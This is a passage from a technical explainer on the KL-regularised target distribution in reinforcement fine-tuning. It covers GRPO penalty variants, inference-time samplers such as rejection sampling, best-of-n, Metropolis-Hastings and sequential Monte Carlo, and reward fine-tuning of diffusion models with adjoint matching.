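Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when outcomes are random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probabilities of chance events. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while PPO and GRPO without this division both gave well-calibrated predictions.

Correcting the KL gradient alone does not restore the target distribution, because the reward is still divided by σ while the penalty is not. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that a penalty placed in the reward before normalisation is also divided by σ. With K1 as that penalty, the adjusted reward (the reward minus the penalty) is equal for all responses only at π*, so π* is again the stationary policy.

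### Which recipes keep the penalty

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the standard form of GRPO, with K3 in the loss and a fixed reference model, so the analysis by Vojnovic and Yun applies most directly to it. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, also uses a fixed reference model, with a penalty strength of 0.1. Its penalty formula is the correct reverse KL divergence, but the gradient depends on how the code estimates that divergence.

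*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, includes in its loss the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, averaged over the tokens. This is K1 in the loss, normalized by length. If the code differentiates the formula as written, the reference model drops out of the gradient, so the term cannot keep the policy near it.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty in its GRPO baseline runs, but measures it from the recent copy of the policy that generated the responses. Such a penalty limits each update but does not define a fixed target. Without it, these runs got worse over time when reward came only at the end of a task.

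Other developers correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. Because this ratio also depends on the parameters, differentiating the product accounts for how a change in the policy affects both which samples are drawn and the value of K3 on each sample. Vojnovic and Yun had proposed the same correction for complete responses. The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. If a token is 1,000 times less likely, uncorrected K3 gives it a weight of 999 in the update, while the logarithm in the reverse KL gradient is only 6.9. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead uses K2 in the loss, because K3 was unstable and K1 fell to large negative values as the policy drifted.

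*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. It also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, an influential 2025 recipe, argues against the penalty to save memory and let the policy explore further, and that the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss term.

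### No penalty and a vanishing penalty

If one response has the highest reward, removing the penalty leads to the same policy as shrinking it towards zero. In the original example, that policy always answers D. Verifiable rewards usually produce ties for the highest reward, and then the two methods lead to different policies.

Suppose again that B, C and D are correct and earn 1, while A earns 0. With β = 0, every policy that never answers A is optimal, including one that always answers B and one that divides its answers evenly. Davis and Recht note that a policy only needs a total probability of 1 on correct answers to maximize the objective. Any positive β gives a single optimum, which keeps the reference ratios among B, C and D. As β shrinks, this optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on a correct answer (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as found earlier).

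The limit depends on the kind of penalty. A forward KL penalty has the same limit, because it also preserves the ratios between equally rewarded responses. With an entropy bonus that shrinks to zero instead, B, C and D each end up with a probability of one third.

At β = 0 these policies all score equally on the objective, so the training algorithm determines which one results. Ideal natural-gradient flow ends at the conditioned reference model. Plain gradient ascent does not, even with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, because it favours responses that are already probable. With a separate adjustable score for each response, the policy answers B 88% of the time, C 9% and D 2% by the time accuracy reaches 99%. If training continues indefinitely, B's probability approaches 1, although C and D get the same reward.

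## How can one sample from the target distribution?

Training takes a large amount of computation once, after which the model can generate approximate samples from π* with no more computation than ordinary text generation. The alternative is to leave the reference model unchanged and use extra computation on each response. Several such methods converge to π* as the computation increases, but they may need an impractical amount of it.

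### Why the formula is not enough

It is easy to calculate π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) for any given response y. Turning this value into a probability requires dividing by Z, the sum of such values over every possible response, which has far too many terms to compute. Even if Z were known, it would only give the probability of a given response, and one would still need a way to generate responses in the right proportions.

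One can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference model, but rare responses can dominate the average. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, nearly all of Z comes from D. If one draws twenty samples, there is a 36% chance that none of them is D, and the estimate is then at least 1,100 times too low.

### One token at a time

A language model avoids such sums by generating text token by token, and the target distribution has a token-by-token form too. For a partial response s, let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. The soft value is V(s) = β ln Z(s). Adding up π* over all completions of s gives the probability that a response from the target begins with s:

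π*(s) = π_ref(s) Z(s) / Z

Dividing this expression for s followed by a token a by the same expression for s alone gives the probability of the next token:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × Z(sa)/Z(s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

The target distribution therefore gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does if and only if the token raises the soft value, as Huang and colleagues point out.

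Suppose the four responses are each two tokens long, A and D begin with the token u, and B and C begin with v. At β = 1, the soft value is 0.738 before the first token, 0.458 after u and 1 after v. The reference model gives u a probability of 0.55, so the target gives it a probability of 0.55 × exp(0.458 − 0.738) = 0.415, which is the combined target probability of A and D.

Sampling this way would be exact and fast if the soft values were available, but each one is an average over every possible continuation, so it is as hard to compute as Z. The soft value also differs from the average reward. When β is small, it is close to the best reward that any reasonably likely continuation can reach. After u, the average reward is only 0.18 because ten out of eleven completions are the worthless A, but the soft value at β = 0.1 is 1.76. With a verifiable reward and a small β, Z(s) is nearly proportional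 to the probability that the reference model completes s correctly. Dai and Du note that process reward models, which are networks trained to score partial solutions, can be used in place of Z(s).

### β and the temperature setting

The temperature setting in text-generation software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. It doesn't use a reward, and it isn't equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole responses to the same power.

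For example, suppose one response starts with token A and has a probability of 0.5, while five others start with token B and have a probability of 0.1 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.25 for the first and 0.01 for each of the others, so after rescaling the first has a probability of 0.83. Squaring token by token (τ = 0.5) leaves the first response at 0.5, because A and B are equally likely and remain so. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two procedures differ in general. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the token-level version as a local change and the whole-response version as a global one.

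The whole-response version, known as the power distribution, is the target distribution when the reward is ln π_ref(y) and β = 1/(α − 1). It is proportional to π_ref(y)^α. For example, α = 2 gives β = 1.

Sharpening a fine-tuned model is also different from training it with a smaller β. Squaring π* doubles the weight on the reward, but it squares the reference probabilities as well:

| Response | Target at β = 1 | Its square, rescaled | Target at β = 0.5 |
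|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.076 |
| B | 0.390 | 0.546 | 0.338 |
| C | 0.195 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
| D | 0.177 | 0.112 | 0.416 |

Halving β more than doubles the probability of D, but squaring the distribution reduces it because D is rare in the reference model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) show in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that texts sampled from a tuned model trade average reward against average log-likelihood under the reference model, so the decoding method still affects the balance between them.

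### Drawing complete responses and selecting among them

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target. It draws responses from the reference model until it accepts one, accepting each response y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example with β = 1, it always accepts D, accepts B or C 37% of the time and accepts A 14% of the time. It needs about 3.5 tries per sample on average, which is also the factor by which the target raises D's probability. At β = 0.1 it needs about 20 tries, because it accepts almost nothing except D.

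With a verifiable reward and a very small β, the method amounts to retrying until an answer passes, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time takes about 100 tries. The user also has to know r_max. If the user cautiously assumed a maximum of 5 in the example, the samples would still be exact, but each would take about 71 tries at β = 1. If the assumed maximum is too low, responses with rewards above it are all accepted with probability 1, and the samples no longer follow the target.

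Importance resampling draws a fixed number N of responses from the reference model and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/β). With N = 1 this is the same as sampling from the reference model, and as N grows the output distribution approaches the target. If N is too small, the pool lacks some of the responses that the target favours. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, analyse how large N must be when responses are long. In their main example, N must be roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the candidates. By that estimate, a target 10 nats from the reference model needs about 22,000 responses per sample, and one 30 nats away needs about 10¹³. Near this threshold, no other rule for choosing from the pool does better in the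 limit, even one that uses full knowledge of both distributions.

Best-of-n draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It is simpler because it needs no β, but it depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so in the example, best-of-4 would behave identically if D's reward were 200 instead of 2. The table compares best-of-4 with the target distribution at β ≈ 0.69, where both have the same average reward.

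| | Best-of-4 | Target at β ≈ 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.063 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.501 | 0.384 |
| C | 0.251 | 0.192 |
| D | 0.185 | 0.273 |
| Average reward | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0.50 | 0.43 |

For the same average reward, best-of-4 moves slightly further from the reference model than the target distribution, which has the smallest possible divergence for that reward. Dai and Du show that when rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen, best-of-n is exactly the target distribution for a different reward, the logarithm of the response's quantile among the reference model's rewards, with β = 1/(n − 1). Its divergence from the reference model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

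*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when best-of-n matches the target for the original reward. For a single continuous choice, the match is exact only if the reference model's rewards have an upper limit and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. For long outputs, the paper proves that the divergence per token between the two distributions shrinks to zero when n grows exponentially with length, though the total divergence can still grow more slowly than the length. The proof assumes that rewards add up along the text and that each step depends only on a limited context.

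*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) derives a rough equivalent temperature for best-of-n. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives β ≈ 0.73 for n = 10 and β ≈ 0.32 for n = 1,000. Drawing more samples therefore changes the target in best-of-n, whereas in importance resampling it brings the output closer to a fixed target.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

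Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly revises a response, whereas the methods so far generate every candidate from scratch. Each revision depends only on the response before it. The standard version, Metropolis-Hastings, proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the target the chain's long-run distribution. The rule uses the target only through the ratio of two probabilities, so the normalizing constant Z cancels.

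*QUEST* (2024) introduced a form of this method to sample translations according to an automatic quality score, and Faria and Smith adapted it to reward models in a method called QAlign. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random position in the current response and keep the text before it.
2. Let the reference model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new response with probability exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length / new length), or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old one.

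The reference probabilities cancel because the reference model also generates the proposals. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, since a longer response has more positions. The method therefore needs only generated text and rewards, so it can work with a model whose probabilities are private.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, with 1,024 samples per question and β = 0.5. QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for best-of-n, 62.3% for a majority vote over ordinary samples, and 59.2% for a vote weighted by exp(r/β), which is the importance-sampling approach. A DPO-trained version of the model, also with majority voting, averaged 65.6%. The DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks, but QAlign had the higher average because it did better on competition mathematics and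 a test of truthfulness. QAlign's scores come from combining the samples in a chain, by a vote where the questions have definite answers, so they don't measure the quality of a single sample.

Karan and Du used Metropolis-Hastings to sample from the power distribution with α = 4, which requires no external reward. They extended the text in blocks of 192 tokens and made 10 revision attempts after each block. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low decoding temperature, 74.8% with their method and 78.5% after GRPO training on similar problems. Lowering the temperature alone therefore gave most of their method's improvement on MATH500. On programming problems, their method scored 57.3% and the GRPO model 53.7%. Their method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and this factor grows in proportion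 to the length of the response.

The main risk with MCMC is slow mixing, where the chain takes a very long time to visit all the important responses. Consecutive responses share their opening text, and moving from one good solution to a very different one may require passing through worse ones. Karan and Du warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially in unfavourable cases. One cannot tell from the output of a short run whether the chain has missed a whole family of responses.

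Several methods address this problem. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that choosing positions at random wastes computation on tokens that the model would almost certainly write again. They concentrate revisions where the next token is most uncertain, although their sampler is only approximate. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one chain on a sharp distribution and another on a flatter one, where movement is easier, and periodically proposes swapping their responses. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, apply the same idea to partial responses of different lengths, exchanging them between neighbouring levels by adding or removing a block of text.

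Metropolis-Hastings can also propose completely new responses, so it can be compared directly with importance resampling. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for the same number of candidates, the output distribution of Metropolis-Hastings is at least as close to the target as that of importance resampling by every f-divergence. The improvement can be small. In the example with β = 1 and two candidates, Metropolis-Hastings returns D with probability 0.086 and importance resampling with probability 0.079, while the target probability is 0.177.

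### Sequential Monte Carlo

A response can go wrong in its first sentence, and methods that score only complete responses still pay to finish it. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) develops many partial responses, called particles, at once:

1. Extend each particle by one token or a block of tokens.
2. Give it a weight of exp((V̂_new − V̂_old)/β), where V̂ is an estimate of the soft value.
3. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.
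4. At the end, use the true reward in place of the estimate and draw a response from the final particles.

Resampling at every step adds unnecessary randomness, so *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the effective sample size as a guide to when to resample. This is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If four particles had weights of 1, e, e and e², matching the rewards of A, B, C and D at β = 1, their effective sample size would be 2.7.

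SMC approaches the target distribution as the number of particles grows, even with imperfect estimates of the soft value. With a limited number of particles, however, a bad estimate can make the samples very inaccurate. For example, suppose SMC used the average reward to estimate the soft value in the two-token version of the example at β = 0.1. After the first token, a particle that began with v would get about 3,600 times the weight of one that began with u. With 32 particles, resampling would eliminate every u about 99% of the time. No particle could then produce D, although its target probability is 0.9996, and using the true reward at the end would not correct this.

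Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on the error. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

error ≤ √(H² C (1 + χ²) / N)

H is the number of steps, N is the number of particles, C is the largest factor by which the target raises the conditional probability of any step, and χ² bounds the error in the value estimates. For 100 steps, C = 2 and perfect estimates, the bound requires two million particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but Golowich and colleagues also show that ordinary SMC sometimes needs a number that grows at least as fast as √H, even with perfect estimates. This is a flaw in the algorithm, because perfect soft values would allow exact sampling with a single particle. They fix it by accepting or rejecting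 each extension separately. When the estimates are wrong by a constant factor, no method that selects particles without looking ahead can work for all lengths with a fixed number of particles.

In controlled tests with Qwen3-0.6B and 32 particles, the quantities in the bound predicted the sampling error. SMC with 32 particles was also at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of MATH500 mathematics questions. But when the researchers varied the sharpness of the value estimates on ten of these questions, estimates further from the true values often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper estimates are better at removing wrong partial solutions but also remove some correct ones. Good benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that a sampler matches the target distribution.

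Repeated resampling also leaves many of the final particles with shared ancestors, which makes the samples less varied. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measured diversity by counting distinct four-token sequences and found that SMC raised reward only by reducing diversity. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes a similar problem to overconfident process reward models, which make the search nearly greedy.

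### Changing β and adding rewards after training

The exponential form also makes it possible to combine models that developers have already trained. Take the reference model's probability to the power 1 − w, multiply it by the tuned model's probability to the power w, and rescale. If the tuned model has reached its target, the result is

π_ref(y)^(1−w) π*(y)^w ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w r(y)/β)

This is the target distribution for a penalty strength of β/w. In the example, w = 0.5 turns the β = 1 target into the β = 2 target, and w = 2 turns it into the β = 0.5 target. If training stopped short of its target, the formula still holds, but with β ln(π/π_ref), the reward for which the tuned model is optimal, instead of the original reward. A value of w above 1 then magnifies any errors left from training.

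Rewards combine in a similar way. If two models with the same reference model and the same β are optimal for rewards r₁ and r₂, then π₁*(y) π₂*(y) / π_ref(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β). Dividing by π_ref(y) removes the extra copy of the reference model. Kurennoy and colleagues use weights that add up to one, which gives a weighted average of the rewards and needs no division. Developers can then explore different compromises between, say, accuracy and brevity without training a new model for each.

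These identities concern whole responses, and software usually combines the next-token probabilities instead, rescaling at every step. That ignores how the combination will affect later tokens. In the two-token example, the step from β = 1 to β = 0.5 comes out like this:

| Response | Whole responses (exact) | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.338 | 0.472 |
| C | 0.169 | 0.236 |
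| D | 0.416 | 0.247 |

The token-level version chooses u 29% of the time instead of 49%. After u, it chooses between A and D with the correct probabilities, because no tokens follow that choice. Interpolating between the two models causes a much smaller error in this example. At w = 0.5, the token-level version chooses u with probability 0.482 instead of 0.462.

The rescaling factors can be used to correct the samples. Their product over all the tokens of a response is proportional to the ratio of the response's exact probability to its token-level probability, so it can serve as the weight in Metropolis-Hastings, importance resampling or SMC. Kurennoy and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by combining a version of Gemma 4 tuned for accuracy with one tuned for brevity. With three candidates per question, Metropolis-Hastings raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over uncorrected token-level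 mixing and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Generating the three candidates together took 16% to 20% longer than generating one. With 17 candidates, the accuracy gain was only slightly larger (1.1 to 1.3 points). A majority vote over the same 17 candidates was even more accurate, but its answers were longer.

The correction becomes harder as responses grow longer. In a small example from Kurennoy and colleagues, token-level mixing gives one branch a probability of 0.625 instead of 0.5, a divergence of 0.032 nats. For a response that repeats this choice independently 1,000 times, the divergence is 32 nats, and correcting it by selection would take roughly 10¹⁴ candidates.

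### Does a model that revises its own answers obey detailed balance?

Metropolis-Hastings works because its acceptance rule enforces detailed balance. In the long run, the chain moves from any response f to any other response g exactly as often as it moves back. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* argues that a tuned model has this property without any acceptance rule when it repeatedly revises its own answers. If T(g | f) is the probability that the model, shown answer f, replaces it with g, the claim is that some function V of a single answer satisfies

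ln(T(g | f) / T(f | g)) = V(f) − V(g)

The chain would then settle into a Boltzmann distribution proportional to exp(−V), with V as the energy.

The proof treats each revision g as a response to the prompt f, and it needs three assumptions. Training must have reached the target distribution exactly. The reward for a revision must be the improvement in some quality score h, so r(f, g) = h(g) − h(f). The pretrained model must already satisfy detailed balance with respect to p_data, the distribution of answers in its training data.

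The published algebra contains an error. The log-ratio of the two transition probabilities includes (r(f, g) − r(g, f))/β. Under the stated assumption, the reward difference is (h(g) − h(f)) − (h(f) − h(g)), which equals 2(h(g) − h(f)), but the proof uses h(g) − h(f). With the missing factor restored, the energy is

V(s) = −2h(s)/β − ln p_data(s) − ln Z(s)

where Z(s) is the partition function when the prompt is the answer s. The right-hand side of the claim is still a difference between two values of one function, so detailed balance survives. The long-run distribution, however, is not the one that the published formula gives.

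Suppose that the pretrained model ignores the earlier answer and draws a new one from p_data. This case satisfies the third assumption. The tuned model then also ignores the earlier answer and draws each new one with probability proportional to p_data(g) exp(h(g)/β), so this must be its long-run distribution. The corrected energy gives this distribution because Z(s) contains a factor of exp(−h(s)/β) that cancels half of the quality term. The published energy gives p_data alone, as if tuning had no effect. For the four responses at β = 1, with their rewards as h and the reference model as p_data, the tuned model would answer D 17.7% of the time, while the published formula gives 5%.

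A reward that depends only on the quality of the new answer would lead to the same model, because subtracting h(f) shifts the reward of every revision of f by the same amount.

The assumption about the pretrained model is much harder to accept. The justification is that, at a coarse enough level, the data contain f followed by g about as often as g followed by f. But when people correct themselves in writing, they usually go from a worse answer to a better one, so the symmetry is least plausible for self-correction, where the theorem would be most useful. The paper cites experiments by Song and colleagues that found detailed balance in practice, but a tuned model could pass such a test in one setting and fail it in another. The test doesn't require knowing h or Z. For any three answers f, g and k, the probability of going round them in one direction, T(g | f) × T(k | g) × T(f | k), must equal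 the probability of going round them in the other direction.

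## Does the result hold for diffusion models?

The formula for the target distribution also holds for diffusion models, which developers widely use to generate images and to design molecules and proteins. The proof makes no assumption about how a model produces its outputs. When outputs are continuous, as with the brightness of pixels, probability densities replace probabilities, and an integral replaces the sum in Z:

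Z = ∫ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) dy

Training a diffusion model towards the Boltzmann distribution takes more care than training a language model. The usual penalty compares entire generation processes instead of final outputs, and with many common samplers its optimum is a different distribution.

### Normal distributions in one dimension

Suppose that the output is a single number and that the reference model produces it from a standard normal distribution, with density proportional to exp(−y²/2). If the reward is y itself, the exponent of the target is

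−y²/2 + y/β = −(y − 1/β)²/2 + constant

The target is therefore a normal distribution with mean 1/β and variance 1. Lowering β shifts the distribution without narrowing it, because this reward has no maximum around which probability could concentrate. At β = 0.1 the mean is 10, which the reference model would practically never produce.

A reward of −ky²/2, which is highest at zero, changes the exponent from −y²/2 to −(1 + k/β)y²/2. The mean stays at zero and the variance becomes 1/(1 + k/β), which is 0.5 when k = β and 0.2 when k = 4β. If the reward peaks at a instead of zero, the variance is the same and the mean is a × (k/β)/(1 + k/β), which is a/2 when k = β. If the reward is +ky²/2 and k is at least β, Z is infinite, so there is no target distribution.

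### From noise to an output

A diffusion model starts from random noise, x₀, and refines it in many small steps into an output, x₁ = y. During pretraining, developers mix real examples with noise, for instance as x_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × example, and the network learns to predict the direction toward the example from the mixture. This is equivalent to learning the score, the gradient of the log-density of the mixtures at each noise level. Flow-matching models belong to the same family.

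The steps can be deterministic, so that x₀ fixes the output, or they can add noise. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) write both kinds of sampler as one family and note that, for a perfectly trained model, they all produce the same distribution of outputs. After fine-tuning with a path penalty, the samplers produce different distributions.

### A penalty on whole paths

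A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model that adds noise during sampling can reach the same image by many paths, so the image's probability is hard to compute. Researchers therefore usually penalise the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and reference distributions over whole paths from x₀ to x₁.

This divergence is easy to compute. Fine-tuning adds a push, u, to each step. With and without the push, the step is a draw from a normal distribution with the same variance, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. If u is measured in units of the noise, adding up the steps gives

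path KL = E[ ∫ ½‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt ]

This is the squared control cost from Kappen's work, so fine-tuning becomes a stochastic optimal control problem in which we choose the pushes that maximise the expected reward minus β times this cost. The path KL equals the KL divergence between the final outputs plus an average divergence between the paths leading to each output, so it is never smaller than the penalty in the original objective.

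Training changes the steps but usually leaves the distribution of the starting noise alone. Each x₀ then acts like a separate prompt, and the general proof applies to each one separately:

p*(path) = p_ref(path) × exp(r(x₁)/β) / h₀(x₀)

Here h₀(x₀) is the average of exp(r/β) over the outputs that the reference model produces from x₀. It replaces Z as the normalizing factor, but its value depends on the starting noise.

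### The initial value function bias

Adding up the optimal probabilities of all paths that end at y gives

p*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) × E_ref[1/h₀(x₀) | x₁ = y]

The outputs follow the target distribution only if the last factor is the same for every y. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the error that arises when it varies the initial value function bias, after the soft value of the starting noise, β ln h₀(x₀). *WTF?!* (2026) traces this bias to the same factor, which links the starting noise to the output.

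In the four-response example, suppose that there are two possible starting noises. The first has probability 0.55 and leads to A or D, and the second leads to B or C. At β = 1, the results are:

| Response | Reference | Optimum with the path penalty | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.195 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.234 | 0.177 |

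B and C gain no probability, because every output from their starting noise has the same reward. Under the target, they would have more probability and A would have less, but that requires choosing the second starting noise more often, which this kind of training cannot do.

If the starting noise fully determines the output, h₀(x₀) equals exp(r(y)/β) and cancels the reward, so the optimum is the unchanged reference model. If the output is independent of the starting noise, h₀ equals Z for every x₀ and the optimum is the target.

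In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) solved the cases in between for normal distributions. The table shows the results of their formula for the standard normal reference and a reward that peaks at a, with k = β.

| Squared correlation of starting noise and output | Mean, as a fraction of a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target distribution) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
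| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1 (deterministic sampler) | 0 | 1 |

The bias makes fine-tuning too weak, and reducing β does not fix it. At a squared correlation of 0.5, halving β corrects the mean but shrinks the variance to 0.375, which is too small.

### Learning where to start

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, removed the bias by fine-tuning the starting distribution as well. The optimal starting distribution multiplies the original density of each x₀ by h₀(x₀) and rescales, which cancels the unwanted factor. In the example, this lowers the probability of the first starting noise from 0.55 to 0.415, and all four responses then have their target probabilities. Fine-tuning then doesn't change the distribution of paths that lead to a given output, so the KL divergence between the path distributions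 equals the KL divergence between the output distributions.

The method first estimates the soft value of each starting noise, then trains a second diffusion process to generate better starting noise, and finally trains the pushes from there. Because exp(r/β) is numerically unstable when β is small, Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the average reward from each x₀ instead. This gives the right answer only if the rewards vary around their average in the same way for every x₀. In the example they don't, and the shortcut would give the first starting noise a probability of 0.35.

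The tests of the method used two rewards: predicted binding to a human protein for eight-letter DNA sequences, and predicted brightness for a fluorescent protein. Diversity is the average number of edits needed to turn one sample into another.

| Task and method | Reward | Path KL | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: before fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0 | 5.3 |
| DNA: guidance | 0.81 | 709 | 2.5 |
| DNA: PPO with a KL penalty | 0.98 | 110 | 2.2 |
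| DNA: Uehara and colleagues | 0.98 | 82 | 2.5 |
| Protein: before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Protein: guidance | 0.94 | 624 | 2.1 |
| Protein: PPO with a KL penalty | 0.96 | 95 | 2.0 |
| Protein: Uehara and colleagues | 0.98 | 32 | 2.2 |

With no penalty and no learned starting distribution, the DNA model produced the same sequence every time. None of the comparisons changed only the starting distribution, so they do not show how much it contributed. The path KL is also a poor measure of how much the outputs changed here. If all 65,536 possible DNA sequences were equally likely, singling one out would take only 11 nats, so most of the 82 nats of path KL probably comes from changes in how the model reaches a sequence.

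*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this theory rigorously and extends it to other f-divergences. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) covers generators that produce their output in a single deterministic step. These have no later steps to adjust, so the fine-tuned distribution comes entirely from reweighting the starting noise by exp(r/β).

### Forgetting where the path started

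Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the starting distribution and make the output independent of it. They add so much fresh noise early in the process that no trace of x₀ survives. For the mixtures described above, the standard deviation of this memoryless noise schedule is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t)

The memoryless schedule's noise level is infinite at the start, 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 halfway through and zero at the end. This schedule is needed only during fine-tuning. Afterwards, developers can return to a deterministic sampler and still draw from the target distribution, and the paper proves that no other schedule in the family allows this. In a one-dimensional test, fine-tuning with constant noise produced a biased distribution, while the memoryless schedule produced the correct one.

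Their training algorithm, adjoint matching, needs a reward with a gradient. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate complete paths with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each output.
3. Carry that gradient backwards along the path, using the reference model to work out how a small change at each earlier point would have altered the output.
4. Train the pushes to match the resulting directions by least squares.

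The only stationary point of this procedure is the optimal set of pushes, although a real network may not reach it. The researchers fine-tuned a text-to-image model on ImageReward, a learned predictor of human preferences, and compared it with several methods, including DRaFT-1, which follows the reward's gradient and relies on early stopping to stay near the original model. ClipScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, HPS v2 is a second preference predictor, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt. These results use deterministic sampling:

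| Model | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint matching, 1/β = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, 1/β = 2,500 | 31.64 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint matching, 1/β = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At the weakest penalty, adjoint matching scored slightly higher than DRaFT-1 on both quality measures and kept considerably more diversity, though only about two-thirds of the original amount.

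Even with a β of 1/12,500, the KL penalty can preserve some variety in whole images, because an image contains many numbers and the penalty's effect, negligible for one number, adds up. If each number y contributes −ky²/2 to the reward and β is small, the penalty lowers the average reward by about β/2 per number from its maximum. For 10,000 independent numbers, the total reduction at this β is about 0.4.

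### Later methods

The memoryless schedule is awkward in practice. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that developers have to cap the noise near the start and take smaller steps, and that the strong early noise can weaken the training signal.

*Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin et al., 2026) keeps the memoryless condition but reduces the computation. It replaces the reference process with one simple enough to solve by formula, then corrects the reward for the difference between the two processes' outputs. This leaves the optimal distribution over paths unchanged. The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, another preference predictor, as the reward. It raised PickScore from 20.34 to 23.16 in 16 GPU-hours, while adjoint matching reached 23.00 in 64 GPU-hours. The optimum is a fixed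 point of the faster method, but there is no general guarantee that training converges to it.

Other papers add terms to the objective to protect diversity. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) rewards differences among the images in a group, and limits this bonus because noisy, low-quality images can score as diverse. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) adds rewards that depend on the whole distribution of outputs. Compared with adjusting the KL penalty alone, every version tested improved diversity, stayed closer to the pretrained model, or both, at the same task reward. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns only KL divergence, so another distribution with the same average reward may score higher on a different measure of diversity.

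### Guidance as approximate reweighting

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and steer it during generation, a technique called guidance. The exact correction follows from the formula for the target. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that adding noise to samples from the target gives the reference model's density at that noise level, multiplied by the expected value of exp(r/β) given the noisy state. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

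target score = reference score + ∇V_t(x)/β, where V_t(x) = β ln E_ref[exp(r(x₁)/β) | x_t = x]

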